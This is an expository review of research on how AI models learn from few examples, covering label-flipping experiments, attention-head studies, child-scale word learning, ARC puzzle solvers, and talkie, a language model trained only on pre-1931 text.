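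The two main exceptions were flexible because they could compare images, an ability that MAE-VQGAN got from its training data and SD-VICL from its architecture. MAE-VQGAN was trained to fill in missing parts of figures from computer vision papers. The layouts of these figures vary widely, so filling the gaps required inferring how the panels related to each other. It was also the only model with some success at flipping images. SD-VICL had no training on examples of tasks. It is an existing image generator whose attention mechanism was changed to match parts of the new image with parts of the example. The four remaining models had trained on neatly arranged examples of known tasks, where recognising the task was enough.

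High scores can hide this difference. SD-VICL had the best average rank, but Painter and LVM, another model that mostly switches between tasks, ranked above MAE-VQGAN. Halady and colleagues also describe an ambiguous example. It shows a wolf in a snowy forest, first in grey and then in colour, and the new image is a grey picture of a bison in a forest. The task could be to add plausible colours or to use the colours of the snowy scene. LVM's result was closer to the original photograph of the bison, and SD-VICL's was closer to the example. The six models are specialised research systems, so these results may not hold for large commercial models that take in images and text together.

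### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

Nobody can list the tasks a large language model was trained on, but researchers can change the examples in its prompt. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways a model might use these examples. In **task recognition**, the model identifies a familiar task from the kinds of inputs and the set of labels, then applies what it learned in pretraining, so it makes no difference which label goes with which input. In **task learning**, the model picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels, for which the pairing is essential.

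Suppose the task is to classify film reviews. The labels can separate the two processes as follows.

| Labels in the examples | Label on a glowing review | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | recognition and learning |
| Random | positive or negative, by chance | recognition only |
| Flipped | negative | recognition and learning, which now conflict |
| Meaningless | "foo" | learning only |

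Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models, each with two ways of scoring answers, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered most models' accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. Other changes lowered it more. Accuracy usually fell by 3 to 16 points when unrelated sentences replaced the example texts, and by 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the labels and the model had to predict the label from the text. Removing the pairing of texts and labels altogether made the examples nearly useless.

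Min and colleagues concluded that these models don't learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning a task means picking up how inputs correspond to labels. The models mainly use the examples to pick up what the inputs and answers look like. Min and colleagues also warned that in-context learning may fail on a task whose input-label correspondence the model hasn't already captured, which is close to saying that the task must be among those the model learned in training.

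The result had exceptions, including a drop of nearly 14 points for one model on a dataset of financial news. In a task with two labels, the test also can't distinguish a learner that ignores the labels from one that uses them to decide between the usual meanings and the reversed ones. About half of the random labels are right, so the second learner gets no overall evidence for either option and should fall back on its prior.

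Flipped labels avoid this problem because they consistently contradict the labels' usual meanings. Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped every label in prompts with 16 examples per class and scored the answers against the correct labels. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so the model moved about five sixths of the way to full reversal. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also reports that flipped labels usually make predictions significantly worse in the open LLaMA and Falcon models.

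Large models also did nearly as well with "foo" and "bar" as with real labels, while small ones did much worse. On some harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, only the largest model in a family did better than chance. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, made models better at learning meaningless labels but worse at following flipped ones. When the examples had flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM, measured against the original labels, fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. Post-training seems to have strengthened the usual meanings of the labels more than the ability to learn other ones.

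Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and meaningless labels across 16 datasets and three families of models. With random labels, accuracy was above chance even for models with 350 million weights given eight examples, and it barely improved with larger models or longer prompts. With meaningless labels, accuracy rose steadily with both. The largest OPT and GPT-3 models they tested needed only 16 examples to do as well when the labels were numbers as when they were the correct words. The models did associate "0" with negative reviews, so the researchers had to assign the numbers afresh for every prompt.

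The two processes may interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed both through pretraining and found that the more strongly they competed, the worse the model was at in-context learning.

### A new label for an old distinction

These results refute the idea that language models only use examples to recognise a familiar task, but they don't show that examples teach new concepts. A model that learns to call bad reviews "foo" has learned a new word, but it could already tell good reviews from bad ones. Wittgenstein's learner is in the same position on hearing "This colour is called 'sepia'". Once it is settled that the labels follow the sentiment of the reviews, one bit of information is enough to specify which label means which. For six categories, such as types of question, there are 720 possible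 assignments, and specifying one takes about 9.5 bits.

Finding the right distinction is harder. Reviews also differ in length, topic and style, so when the labels are meaningless, the model must work out that they track sentiment. Large models can evidently do this, but sentiment is an obvious way to sort reviews, so their success may depend a lot on a strong prior toward sentiment.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that a model might connect the patterns in the examples to concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of task recognition. Wei and colleagues ran one test with less familiar material, lists of numbers labeled by a linear rule, and large enough models did better than chance. Pretraining is unlikely to have supplied the particular rule, but, as with the small transformers, it could have supplied the general idea of a linear rule.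 A stricter test would use a task that the training text cannot have contained, such as having a model trained only on text up to 1930 write Python.

Language models may not even be Bayesian. If a Bayesian learner treats the order of its data as irrelevant, its predictions must stay the same on average under its own probabilities. For example, if it gives the next label a 60% chance of being "foo", it must also give the label after that a 60% chance, when averaged over its predictions for the next label. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate this requirement. If so, exact Bayesian inference is at best an approximate description of in-context learning, though the models would still need some inductive bias.

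### Recognition and learning inside the model

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the two processes in a model's attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. Each head adds a list of numbers to the model's representation, and the final representation determines the next word.

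They scored each head in two ways. The recognition score measures how much the head's output points towards the labels as a group. The learning score measures how much of that part of the output favours the correct label over the others. To see the difference, suppose that a representation has just three numbers, which give the support for "positive", "negative" and some irrelevant word:

| Step | positive | negative | irrelevant word | Answer |
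|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either head | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | irrelevant word |
| A recognition head adds (1, 1, 0) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | negative |
| A learning head adds (0.3, −0.3, 0) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | positive |

Recognition heads make the model answer with one of the labels, and learning heads determine which one. Yang and colleagues found both types in Llama 3 and several other models. They disabled the top 3% of each type in prompts with eight examples and averaged the results over seven datasets. Disabling the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were labels at all from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the learning heads reduced this share by only about 10 points, but lowered accuracy by about 30. Recognition heads attended more to the labels in the examples, while learning heads attended more to the new input.

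Two experiments with altered prompts supported the separation. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that there was no mapping to learn, disabling the learning heads made almost no difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", disabling the learning heads had as much effect as before.

The two types of head clearly do different jobs, but "recognition" and "learning" have narrower meanings here than in the label experiments. A recognition head promotes the permitted answers, which doesn't amount to identifying the concept behind them. A learning head helps choose the right answer, but if the labels are "positive" and "negative", a model can choose correctly using what it learned in pretraining, without learning anything from the example pairs. The test with arbitrary labels is better evidence of learning, though even there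 the model may be attaching new labels to a distinction it already knew.

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested how much of what a model gets from examples fits into a single representation. They gave Google's Gemma 3 models examples of 14 simple tasks, such as finding antonyms or translating words into French. They then copied the model's representation at the colon just before the answer into a prompt with no examples. For 12 of the tasks, the model could then do much of what it had done with the examples, and representations from longer prompts worked better. Representations from most other positions had no such effect, although a probe could identify the task from them. In these tasks the model seems to select an ability it already has, since the representation is small and the ability to find an antonym must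 already be in the weights.

The other two tasks were to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. The models became much better at counting as they saw more examples, but the copied representation recovered less than half of their accuracy, even after 32 examples. Li and colleagues suggest that counting may require the model to keep track of intermediate results, a process that one representation cannot start. Another possible explanation is that the models built the procedure from the examples, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

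## Learners with little or no pretraining

Nearly all the language and image models discussed so far were pretrained on far more text or pictures than a person encounters in a lifetime. They needed some background to learn from a few examples, but perhaps not that much. Children learn words from a tiny fraction of the language used to train a large model. A network's designers can also build general concepts into its architecture or training procedure before it receives any data. Researchers have tested how well networks can learn with little or no pretraining by training them on about as much language as a young child hears, and by giving small networks abstract puzzles that require no language.

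### Practice at inferring words

A child who hears that Susie learned to ski last winter, and that people ski on snowy mountains, can work out roughly what skiing is. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Minnow, a method for training models to make this kind of inference. Each training episode takes five sentences that contain the same word, replaces that word with a marker, and joins the sentences. The model predicts the resulting text one word at a time, as in ordinary pretraining, and it predicts the later sentences better if it uses the earlier ones to infer what the marker stands for. The marker is the same in every episode but replaces a different word each time, so the model cannot store a meaning for it and has to get better at working out the meaning from context.

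Wang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two collections of text. One is speech to young children, with 5.8 million tokens (roughly words) and 7,790 different words to infer. The other adds sources such as children's books and Wikipedia, and has 7.8 million tokens and 15,821 words to infer. A child hears roughly 3 to 12 million words a year, so each collection is about a year's worth. Large language models typically train on at least ten thousand times more language than any one person could receive. Between episodes, the small models also trained on ordinary sentences, which helped them learn the rest of the language.

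In the test, each small model received four words it had not encountered before, with four example sentences per word, and had to decide which word belonged in a new sentence. It chose the word whose examples made the new sentence most probable. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Model | Speech to children | Mixed text |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained with Minnow | 72% | 77% |
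| Llama-3 8B, a large pretrained model | 71% | 78% |
| Llama-3 8B after Minnow training | 79% | 87% |

For the last row, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only the weights that represent the marker and the separator between sentences, and froze the rest of Llama. Such a small change can hardly have taught Llama much about English, so the pretrained model must already have had most of what it needed for the higher score. When both models have Minnow training, the large model leads by 7 to 10 points.

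That lead is small for such a difference in data, but the test is fairly forgiving. A sentence about snow probably belongs with other sentences about snow, so a model can often choose correctly from the topic alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also gave Llama a stricter test. After one sentence for each of two new words, such as a noun and a verb, it had to tell them apart in test sentences on unrelated topics. Minnow training raised its accuracy from 64% to 83%, where guessing would give 50%. Llama's pretraining data also probably included most of the test words, so Llama may have recognised them from their contexts, which the small models could not do.

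Wang and colleagues suggest that learners may become as efficient as people by practising many similar learning tasks, without strict built-in biases. Minnow's episodes teach something like an overhypothesis, that a word's earlier uses are a guide to its later ones. But a model can infer "ski" from "snow" and "mountain" only if it has learned those words, and the Minnow model still needed millions of words of text to learn them.

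### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

Minnow's models learn words only from other words, not by ostension, which connects words with things. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, studied that connection using recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings they used cover 61 hours, about 1% of his waking life in that period, and contain 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

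One network turned each frame into a point in a space, and another did the same for each utterance. Training moved the two points closer together if the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and further apart otherwise. The vision network had already trained on the child's footage without any words, so this learner had pretraining, but only on what one child had seen.

Vong and colleagues tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures to choose from. One test used 22 words and frames from the child's own surroundings. The other used 64 words and photographs of single objects on a white background.

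| Model | Child's surroundings | Objects on white |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with an untrained vision network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The shuffled version scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had learned its words from what was in view when people spoke. The version with an untrained vision network did much worse than the full model, so the earlier training on pictures also mattered. With its enormous training set, CLIP scored only 5 points higher than the full model on images of the child's surroundings but 65 points higher on the plain photographs.

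Vong and colleagues conclude that a learner can make real progress in learning words without strong built-in constraints, such as the shape bias or an assumption that different words have different meanings. That seems right, but their test doesn't require the model to identify which part of a scene a word refers to. A model that linked "crib" with a whole bedroom could still pick the right frame. When Vong and colleagues mapped which areas of a picture most affected the model's choice, those areas often matched the object for "ball" and "car", but sometimes didn't for "cat" and "paper". The model's error with "hand" shows the ambiguity of reference that Quine described. People around the child mostly said the word while he was playing with sand, and the model associated it with sand.

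The network's training also differed from a child's experience in ways that could help or hurt it. It received written words with spaces between them and went through the same data many times, but it learned from still frames and could not act on anything. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* points out that a head camera records what is in an infant's view but not what the infant attends to. It cites eye-tracking research in which infants who heard an object's name looked mainly at one object. If children generally do this, they consider fewer possible meanings at a time than the network had to. The network did benefit from the child's decisions about what to approach and pick up, since these affected what the camera recorded.

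The frames for the first study's 22-word test came from the same videos as the training data. In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, Vong and Lake (2026) checked whether this had inflated the score. They used speech-recognition software to transcribe about 500 hours of video from three children, including the child in the first study. A model trained on the original videos with the new transcripts scored 56.9%, and one trained only on other videos from that child scored 57.1%. The model's success therefore didn't depend on having seen the test scenes. Training on all of that child's videos, about three and a half times the original amount of data, raised the score only to 63.2%.

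Results varied between children. On a new test of 41 words, with frames from each child's own surroundings, the best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. On objects against a white background, the model for the first child scored 36 to 37%, and those for the other two scored about 30% and 28%, barely better than guessing. The parents of the child whose model scored lowest on the 41 words often talked to each other about things that weren't in view. Vong and Lake counted 9,320 pairs in which the frame closely matched the utterance for the first child, but only 3,223 and 3,514 for the others. Changing the language network made little difference.

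Brenden Lake, the senior researcher on the first study, told Scientific American that today's models don't need as much input as they get. That appears to be true for learning common nouns in a familiar home. But the scores on plain photographs suggest that a much larger and more varied set of pictures helps a model recognise objects outside the place where it learned their names.

### ARC and the single puzzle

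Both of these learners still needed thousands of sentences or hours of video. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) can be used to test a learner with far less data. François Chollet published it in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Each puzzle usually shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and must get every square right. The rules draw on ideas such as objects, counting, geometry and the pursuit of goals. An average person can solve about 76% of the 400 easier puzzles that Chollet provided for training. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025.

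In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) solved some ARC-AGI puzzles with a network that had no pretraining. Their system, CompressARC, starts each puzzle with 76,000 random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 34.75% of the training puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, puts CompressARC's score on ARC-AGI-2 at about 4%.

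CompressARC looks for a short description of the whole puzzle, including the missing answer. Suppose each grid has 10 by 10 squares in ten possible colours, and the rule is to copy the input but turn red squares blue. Listing the colours of one output grid takes 100 × log₂ 10, or about 332 bits. The rule takes about 7 bits to name its two colours, plus a few more for its form, and it covers every output grid. An answer that broke the rule in one square would add about 10 bits to specify the square and its colour, so the shortest description contains the answer that follows the rule.

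No computer can try every possible description, so Liao and Gu use a neural network that turns random numbers into a complete set of grids. Training adjusts both its weights and the distribution of those numbers to minimise

loss = information in the input numbers + information needed to correct the known grids

The missing answer doesn't count towards the loss. The network fills it in using whatever regularities it found in the known grids.

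Which description is shortest depends on the language used. In a language with a word for "grue" but none for "green", Goodman's strange prediction about emeralds would have the shorter description. In CompressARC, the architecture serves as that language. Liao and Gu also leave the network's weights out of the description length, a choice they call somewhat reckless. Even at one bit each, the weights would take 76,000 bits, while eight grids of the largest size, 30 by 30, take about 24,000. A preference for short descriptions therefore explains only part of the system's success, and the rest depends on which rules the architecture makes easy to express.

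Liao and Gu built a good deal into it:

- The order of the examples doesn't matter, and neither does the choice of colours. If someone recolours, rotates or flips a whole puzzle, the network treats it in the same way as the original.
- The network has separate places to store information about examples, colours, directions, rows and columns, and about many combinations of these.
- Some layers move a pattern by one square, and others carry a value along a line in any of eight directions.
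- Black has a special status, because it is usually the background.
- The answer can only contain colours that appear somewhere in the puzzle.
- If each known output grid is the same size as its input, the answer will be too. Otherwise, if all the known outputs share one size, the answer has that size.

One of the puzzles shows how the network uses these assumptions. Light blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on whether it lies above, below, left or right of the middle. After about 350 training steps, the network was colouring these boxes correctly. By the end, only four of its 18 kinds of storage still held any information. One contained a table that matched colours with directions, and two others recorded the positions of the dividing lines. The examples had supplied the entries in the table, but Liao and Gu had provided a place for such a table before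 the network received the puzzle, so Wittgenstein's phrase about the chess king, that the place for it was already prepared, applies almost literally.

CompressARC fails at tasks that need abilities its designers did not build in. It cannot count, tell whether a shape is connected, extend a pattern over a long distance or simulate an agent's behaviour. It also cannot solve puzzles whose rule is to rotate or reflect a shape. Its built-in symmetry makes it treat rotated and reflected versions of a puzzle alike, but doesn't give it an operation for rotating or reflecting one shape within a grid. Liao and Gu attribute the system's abilities to particular layers that they designed to provide them.

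A U-Net, a standard image network, trained on one puzzle at a time in the same way, solved only 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. It lacked both the special layers and the search for a short description, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. An earlier program with no neural network and no training scored 40% on a private set of puzzles by searching through possible rules. Well-chosen building blocks, whether layers or lines of code, evidently help on ARC. Liao and Gu also used the training puzzles to work out which biases to build in, so those puzzles influenced the system's design even though the network never trained on them.

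### Many small changes to a few puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model lies between CompressARC and a large pretrained model. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained this network of 7 million weights only on ARC puzzles and 160 similar ones. It has two layers, which it applies repeatedly. In each round, it updates its internal state several times and then uses that state to revise its current answer. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

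The network had more training data than the original puzzles, because Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 altered copies of each one by swapping colours, rotating or flipping the grids, and shifting their contents. Training on these copies teaches the network some of the symmetries that are built into CompressARC's layers. In both systems, a person decided beforehand that a puzzle stays essentially the same when its colours change.

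The training data also included the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, though not the answers to be predicted, and the network learned a separate identifying code for each puzzle. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that a publicly released version solved 40% of the puzzles with the right codes and none with blank or random ones. They suggest that each code may retrieve a small program for its puzzle, although they didn't look inside the network to check. The model therefore learns each rule during training, from a thousand versions of the example pairs, whereas a language model learns one at test time from a few examples in its prompt.

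Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that a quarter of the score came from voting, in which the model answers 1,000 altered versions of a puzzle and gives the most common answer. With one attempt at the original version, it solved 29.25% of the puzzles. The repeated revisions added little during the test, raising accuracy from 38.25% after the first round to 40.5% at the end, though they may still have helped the model learn during training.

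Jolicoeur-Martineau tried replacing attention with a simpler layer that has fixed connections between positions. The effect depended on the kind of puzzle:

| Puzzle | With attention | With fixed connections |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard Sudoku | 74.7% | 87.4% |
| Large mazes | 85.3% | 0.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 44.6% | 29.6% |

Fixed connections suit Sudoku's small grid, where the same squares always constrain each other, but they made the network useless for mazes. An architectural bias that helps with one kind of grid puzzle can therefore be wrong for another.

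### How far large models have moved ahead

In 2025, the Tiny Recursive Model looked competitive with much larger systems. Jolicoeur-Martineau compared it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2, and with DeepSeek R1, which scored lower on both. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* show how much this had changed by November 2026.

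| System | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | the puzzle itself | 20% | about 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC and similar puzzles | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | large-scale pretraining | 22.7% | 1.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | large-scale pretraining | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| GPT-6.2 | large-scale pretraining | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The comparison is inexact because the small systems' scores come from public puzzles, while ARC Prize keeps some of its test puzzles private. Large models may also have trained on public ARC puzzles, and their developers have had years to improve them on this kind of task. But the difference on ARC-AGI-2 is far too large for the choice of puzzles to explain. Large-scale pretraining also does not guarantee a high score. Nemotron, a model that NVIDIA released in October 2026, did about as well as CompressARC on ARC-AGI-1 and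 worse on ARC-AGI-2. The best models' results must also depend on their post-training and on how much reasoning they do before answering.

So massive pretraining isn't the only source of the background that learning from a few examples requires. Designers can build some of it in directly, as Liao and Gu did with colour and direction, and a training procedure can provide some through practice, as Minnow does. But this background is narrow. CompressARC's general terms apply only to coloured grids and don't include number. Minnow and the head-camera model have more general architectures, but they get nearly all their concepts from data. Designers can also build in only what they can state as a symmetry, a kind of storage or an operation. They can do this for "colour" on a grid, because exchanging two colours is a precise mathematical step. Nobody knows how to do it for "harm", so a model's background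 for learning that concept has to come mainly from its data.

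## A language model from 1930 shown Python

Researchers can use a model trained only on old text to test what a few examples can do when the training data lack a concept. Such a model can learn a great deal of language without encountering concepts that did not exist yet.

### talkie and its twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a twin on modern web text, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. If the twin can learn something from examples and talkie can't, the difference comes from their training text.

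The two models are about equally good at basic language understanding and at handling numbers. The twin does better on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves its lead. talkie does better on material from its own period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on English texts from 1831 to 1930, and talkie picked the right words to fill a gap 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the twin.

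Levine and colleagues tested programming with HumanEval, a set of short problems that each describe a Python function in English and ask for the code. The prompt also included other Python functions, chosen at random, as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and solved it if at least one program worked. They tested pairs of models of increasing scale. The models trained on old text scored far below their twins but improved slowly with scale. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

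The gap between the twins doesn't measure how well each learns from examples, because web text contains Python and the modern twin could rely on the Python it learned in pretraining. A model trained on modern text without any code would be a better comparison. Its training text would discuss computers and programs, but it would still have to learn Python from the prompt.

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) ran a related test on modern models, which already know how to program, using Gleam and MoonBit, two programming languages that hardly appear in their training data. Fine-tuning worked better than examples in the prompt, and further pretraining on 28 million tokens of Gleam or 14 million of MoonBit helped more than fine-tuning. Even a model with all the general concepts of programming has trouble learning a whole language from a prompt, so talkie's low scores can't be due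 entirely to its lacking the concept of a program.

### Changing a plus to a minus

talkie's most interesting success was with a cipher. The problem supplied a function that encodes a text by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and asked for a function that decodes it. The encoding function does three things to each letter:

1. It turns the letter into a number, with "a" as 0 and "z" as 25, and adds 5.
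2. It divides by 26 and keeps the remainder, so that letters pushed past "z" start again from "a".
3. It turns the result back into a letter.

The letter "y" is number 24. Adding 5 gives 29, and the remainder is 3, which is "d". talkie's answer was a copy of this function with "+ 5" changed to "- 5". Decoding "d" then gives 3 − 5 = −2. Python defines the remainder of −2 as 24, so the result is "y" again. In some languages, such as C, the remainder would be −2, and the same edit would fail when decoding the first five letters of the alphabet. talkie had no information about which rule Python uses, so its success was partly luck.

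Levine and colleagues write that the success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. If that is right, the concept of an inverse almost certainly came from pretraining. People wrote about ciphers, and about subtraction undoing addition, long before 1931, and the problem describes the required output in plain English as the "decoded string". The prompt would have shown talkie how an unfamiliar notation expresses something it could already represent, so talkie would have been selecting a concept from its inventory, with some skill at matching symbols to meanings. Talkie lacked the concept of a computer program, and the answer doesn't show that it acquired one, because someone could make the same edit while reading the line as an odd-looking formula.

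Talkie could also have produced the correct decoder by chance. The line contains three plus or minus signs, and only one of the three swaps produces a working decoder. Suppose a model copies the function but flips one of the signs at random in 5% of its attempts. Each attempt then has a 1.7% chance of being right, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 81%. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence of understanding. It would help to know how often talkie flipped the right sign compared with the others. A cipher that no sign change can undo, such as one that swaps letters according to a table, would be a harder test.

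### Text from after 1930

All this assumes that talkie's training text ends in 1930, but some later text got in. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents that looked too modern, yet an earlier version of the model, with 7 billion weights, could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The 13-billion version has learned details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

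In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowledge of later events had leaked into talkie. They asked its chat version about 1,025 events from after 1930, and 0.9% of its answers contained a correct detail that wasn't in the question, compared with 53.3% for 719 earlier events. They also trained their own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. An early version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, whose later volumes had passed the date filter because library records dated the whole series to 1789, the year it began.

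A scientific journal founded before 1931 could bring articles about computers into talkie's training text in the same way. Scanned pages of Python are much less likely, since the language dates from 1991. Leaked text could only have helped talkie with programming, so it can't explain the low scores, but it does make the few successes harder to interpret.

Poor transcription works in the opposite direction. All of talkie's text had to be transcribed from scans of printed pages. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Some of the gap between talkie and its twin may therefore be due to transcription errors rather than missing concepts, although these errors should also have hurt talkie's basic language skills, which are nearly as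 good as its twin's.

### A hundred thousand examples

Talkie learned very little programming from a few examples, but much more from a large number. In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 records of an AI agent working on software problems. The test was 446 real problems from existing software projects, which are far harder than the short functions in HumanEval. With one attempt at each problem, the fine-tuned talkie solved 4.48% on average, or about 20. The modern twin solved 5.75%, or about 26, after the same fine-tuning, but the margins of error overlap.

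A model that began with almost no exposure to computing ended up scoring nearly the same as one pretrained on the web. Both scores are very low, and the two models may simply have solved the same easy problems, so a larger difference could appear on a test of moderate difficulty for them. The result also doesn't show how much the old text contributed, because there was no untrained network for comparison. But it suggests that the missing concept was not a permanent obstacle. The architecture could represent what programming requires, as Fodor's argument about expressive power would predict, and enough data could train it to do so, but the few examples in a prompt could not supply that much information.

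Larger models would show whether the slow rise in HumanEval scores continues. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training one at the level of GPT-3. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. Researchers could also give the same examples of an invention to models with cutoffs before and after it was invented. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists a family of models, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

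### Old terms for unknown things

Without the concept "dog", Xu and Tenenbaum's learner became certain that the new word meant "animal". Models trained on old text might make similar mistakes, putting an unknown thing under the nearest term they have. The best-known example comes from TimeCapsule, a model with 1.2 billion weights trained on texts published between 1800 and 1875. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) report in *TIMECAPSULE* that it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". In their interpretation, the model went from "computer" to calculation, then to statistics, then to the statistics of births and deaths, and finally to diseased lungs. They call this ontological repair, meaning that the model rebuilt an impossible concept from those available in its period.

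The raw output gives less reason to believe this. It reads "the right lung is enlarged and hypertrophied" and continues with pus, but it doesn't say that a computer is any of these things. About 7% of the training documents were medical, so lungs may have come up by chance. The model is also very weak. When Luo and colleagues asked it about 394 events from before its cutoff, it never gave both the right year and another correct detail. It scored 25.9% on a test of common sense, where guessing gives 25%. Grigorian and Yaghoobian didn't test the chain of associations they propose. A simple check would be to replace "computer" with a nonsense word and see whether the lungs still appear.

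In 1875, "computer" already meant a person who does calculations. The output for "airplane" is a slightly better example. It mentions something built in England that was quite useless in the open air, and then an air pump. The model may have relied on the first syllable, which is a fairly shallow way of putting an unknown thing under an old term.

talkie is a much better model, and its descriptions of the future are coherent. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports its picture of 2026, in which railways cross a Europe of a billion people and steamships link London and New York in ten days. Liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five days by 1930. On this point talkie seems to have repeated an old prediction instead of working forward from what its own period knew.

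TypewriterLM shows that a model can also give the wrong meaning of a word when the right one is probably in its training text. Luo and colleagues prompted it to define nine words that changed their meaning during the Industrial Revolution. It defined "train" and "gear" in terms of railways, and a wheel as a disk "revolved by a locomotive". But it defined a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses, and "matches" as the act of matching things, although people had been lighting fires with matches for decades by 1913. Luo and colleagues note that a different prompt might bring out a different meaning. If the model represents the kind of match that lights a fire, one sentence about striking a match should be enough to get that meaning, but a similar sentence about a computer could not work if the model represents nothing suitable for the word.

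### Giving a frozen model a new word

Researchers have also tried to add concepts to models directly by giving them new words. A language model starts by converting each word into a list of numbers, called the word's embedding. Researchers can add a word to the vocabulary by choosing an embedding for it and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) notes, as an advantage of this approach, that the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

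In *CoLLEGe*, Teehan, Lake and Ren (2024) built a small network that produces a new word's embedding from a few sentences that use it. The network turns each sentence, with the word blanked out, into a list of numbers and averages the lists, much as the prototype rule averaged pictures of coatis. In training, it learned to produce embeddings that help a frozen language model, Llama 2, predict other sentences with the same word.

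One test used 44 vocabulary questions from a guide to the GRE, an American exam for graduate admissions. Teehan and colleagues replaced every answer option with an invented word and provided up to four sentences using each word. Guessing would be right 8.1% of the time.

| Sentences per word | CoLLEGe | Same sentences in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 40.5% | 17.7% |
| 3 | 42.7% | 19.8% |
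| 4 | 44.5% | 21.8% |

Llama 2 scored 75% when given the real words instead of invented ones, so it already had most of these concepts, and CoLLEGe's task was to link the invented words to them. The training encouraged this by rewarding embeddings that made the model's predictions match those it made with the original word.

CoLLEGe's mistakes were often close to the right meaning. From one sentence about a therapist treating a migraine, it led the model to define "acupressure" as a substance that heals or soothes part of the body. It also led the model to define a rare fungus as a plant that resembles a mushroom. Teehan and colleagues say that the embeddings sometimes capture the general idea but lose the details. The sentence about acupressure, though, didn't contain enough information for a much better definition.

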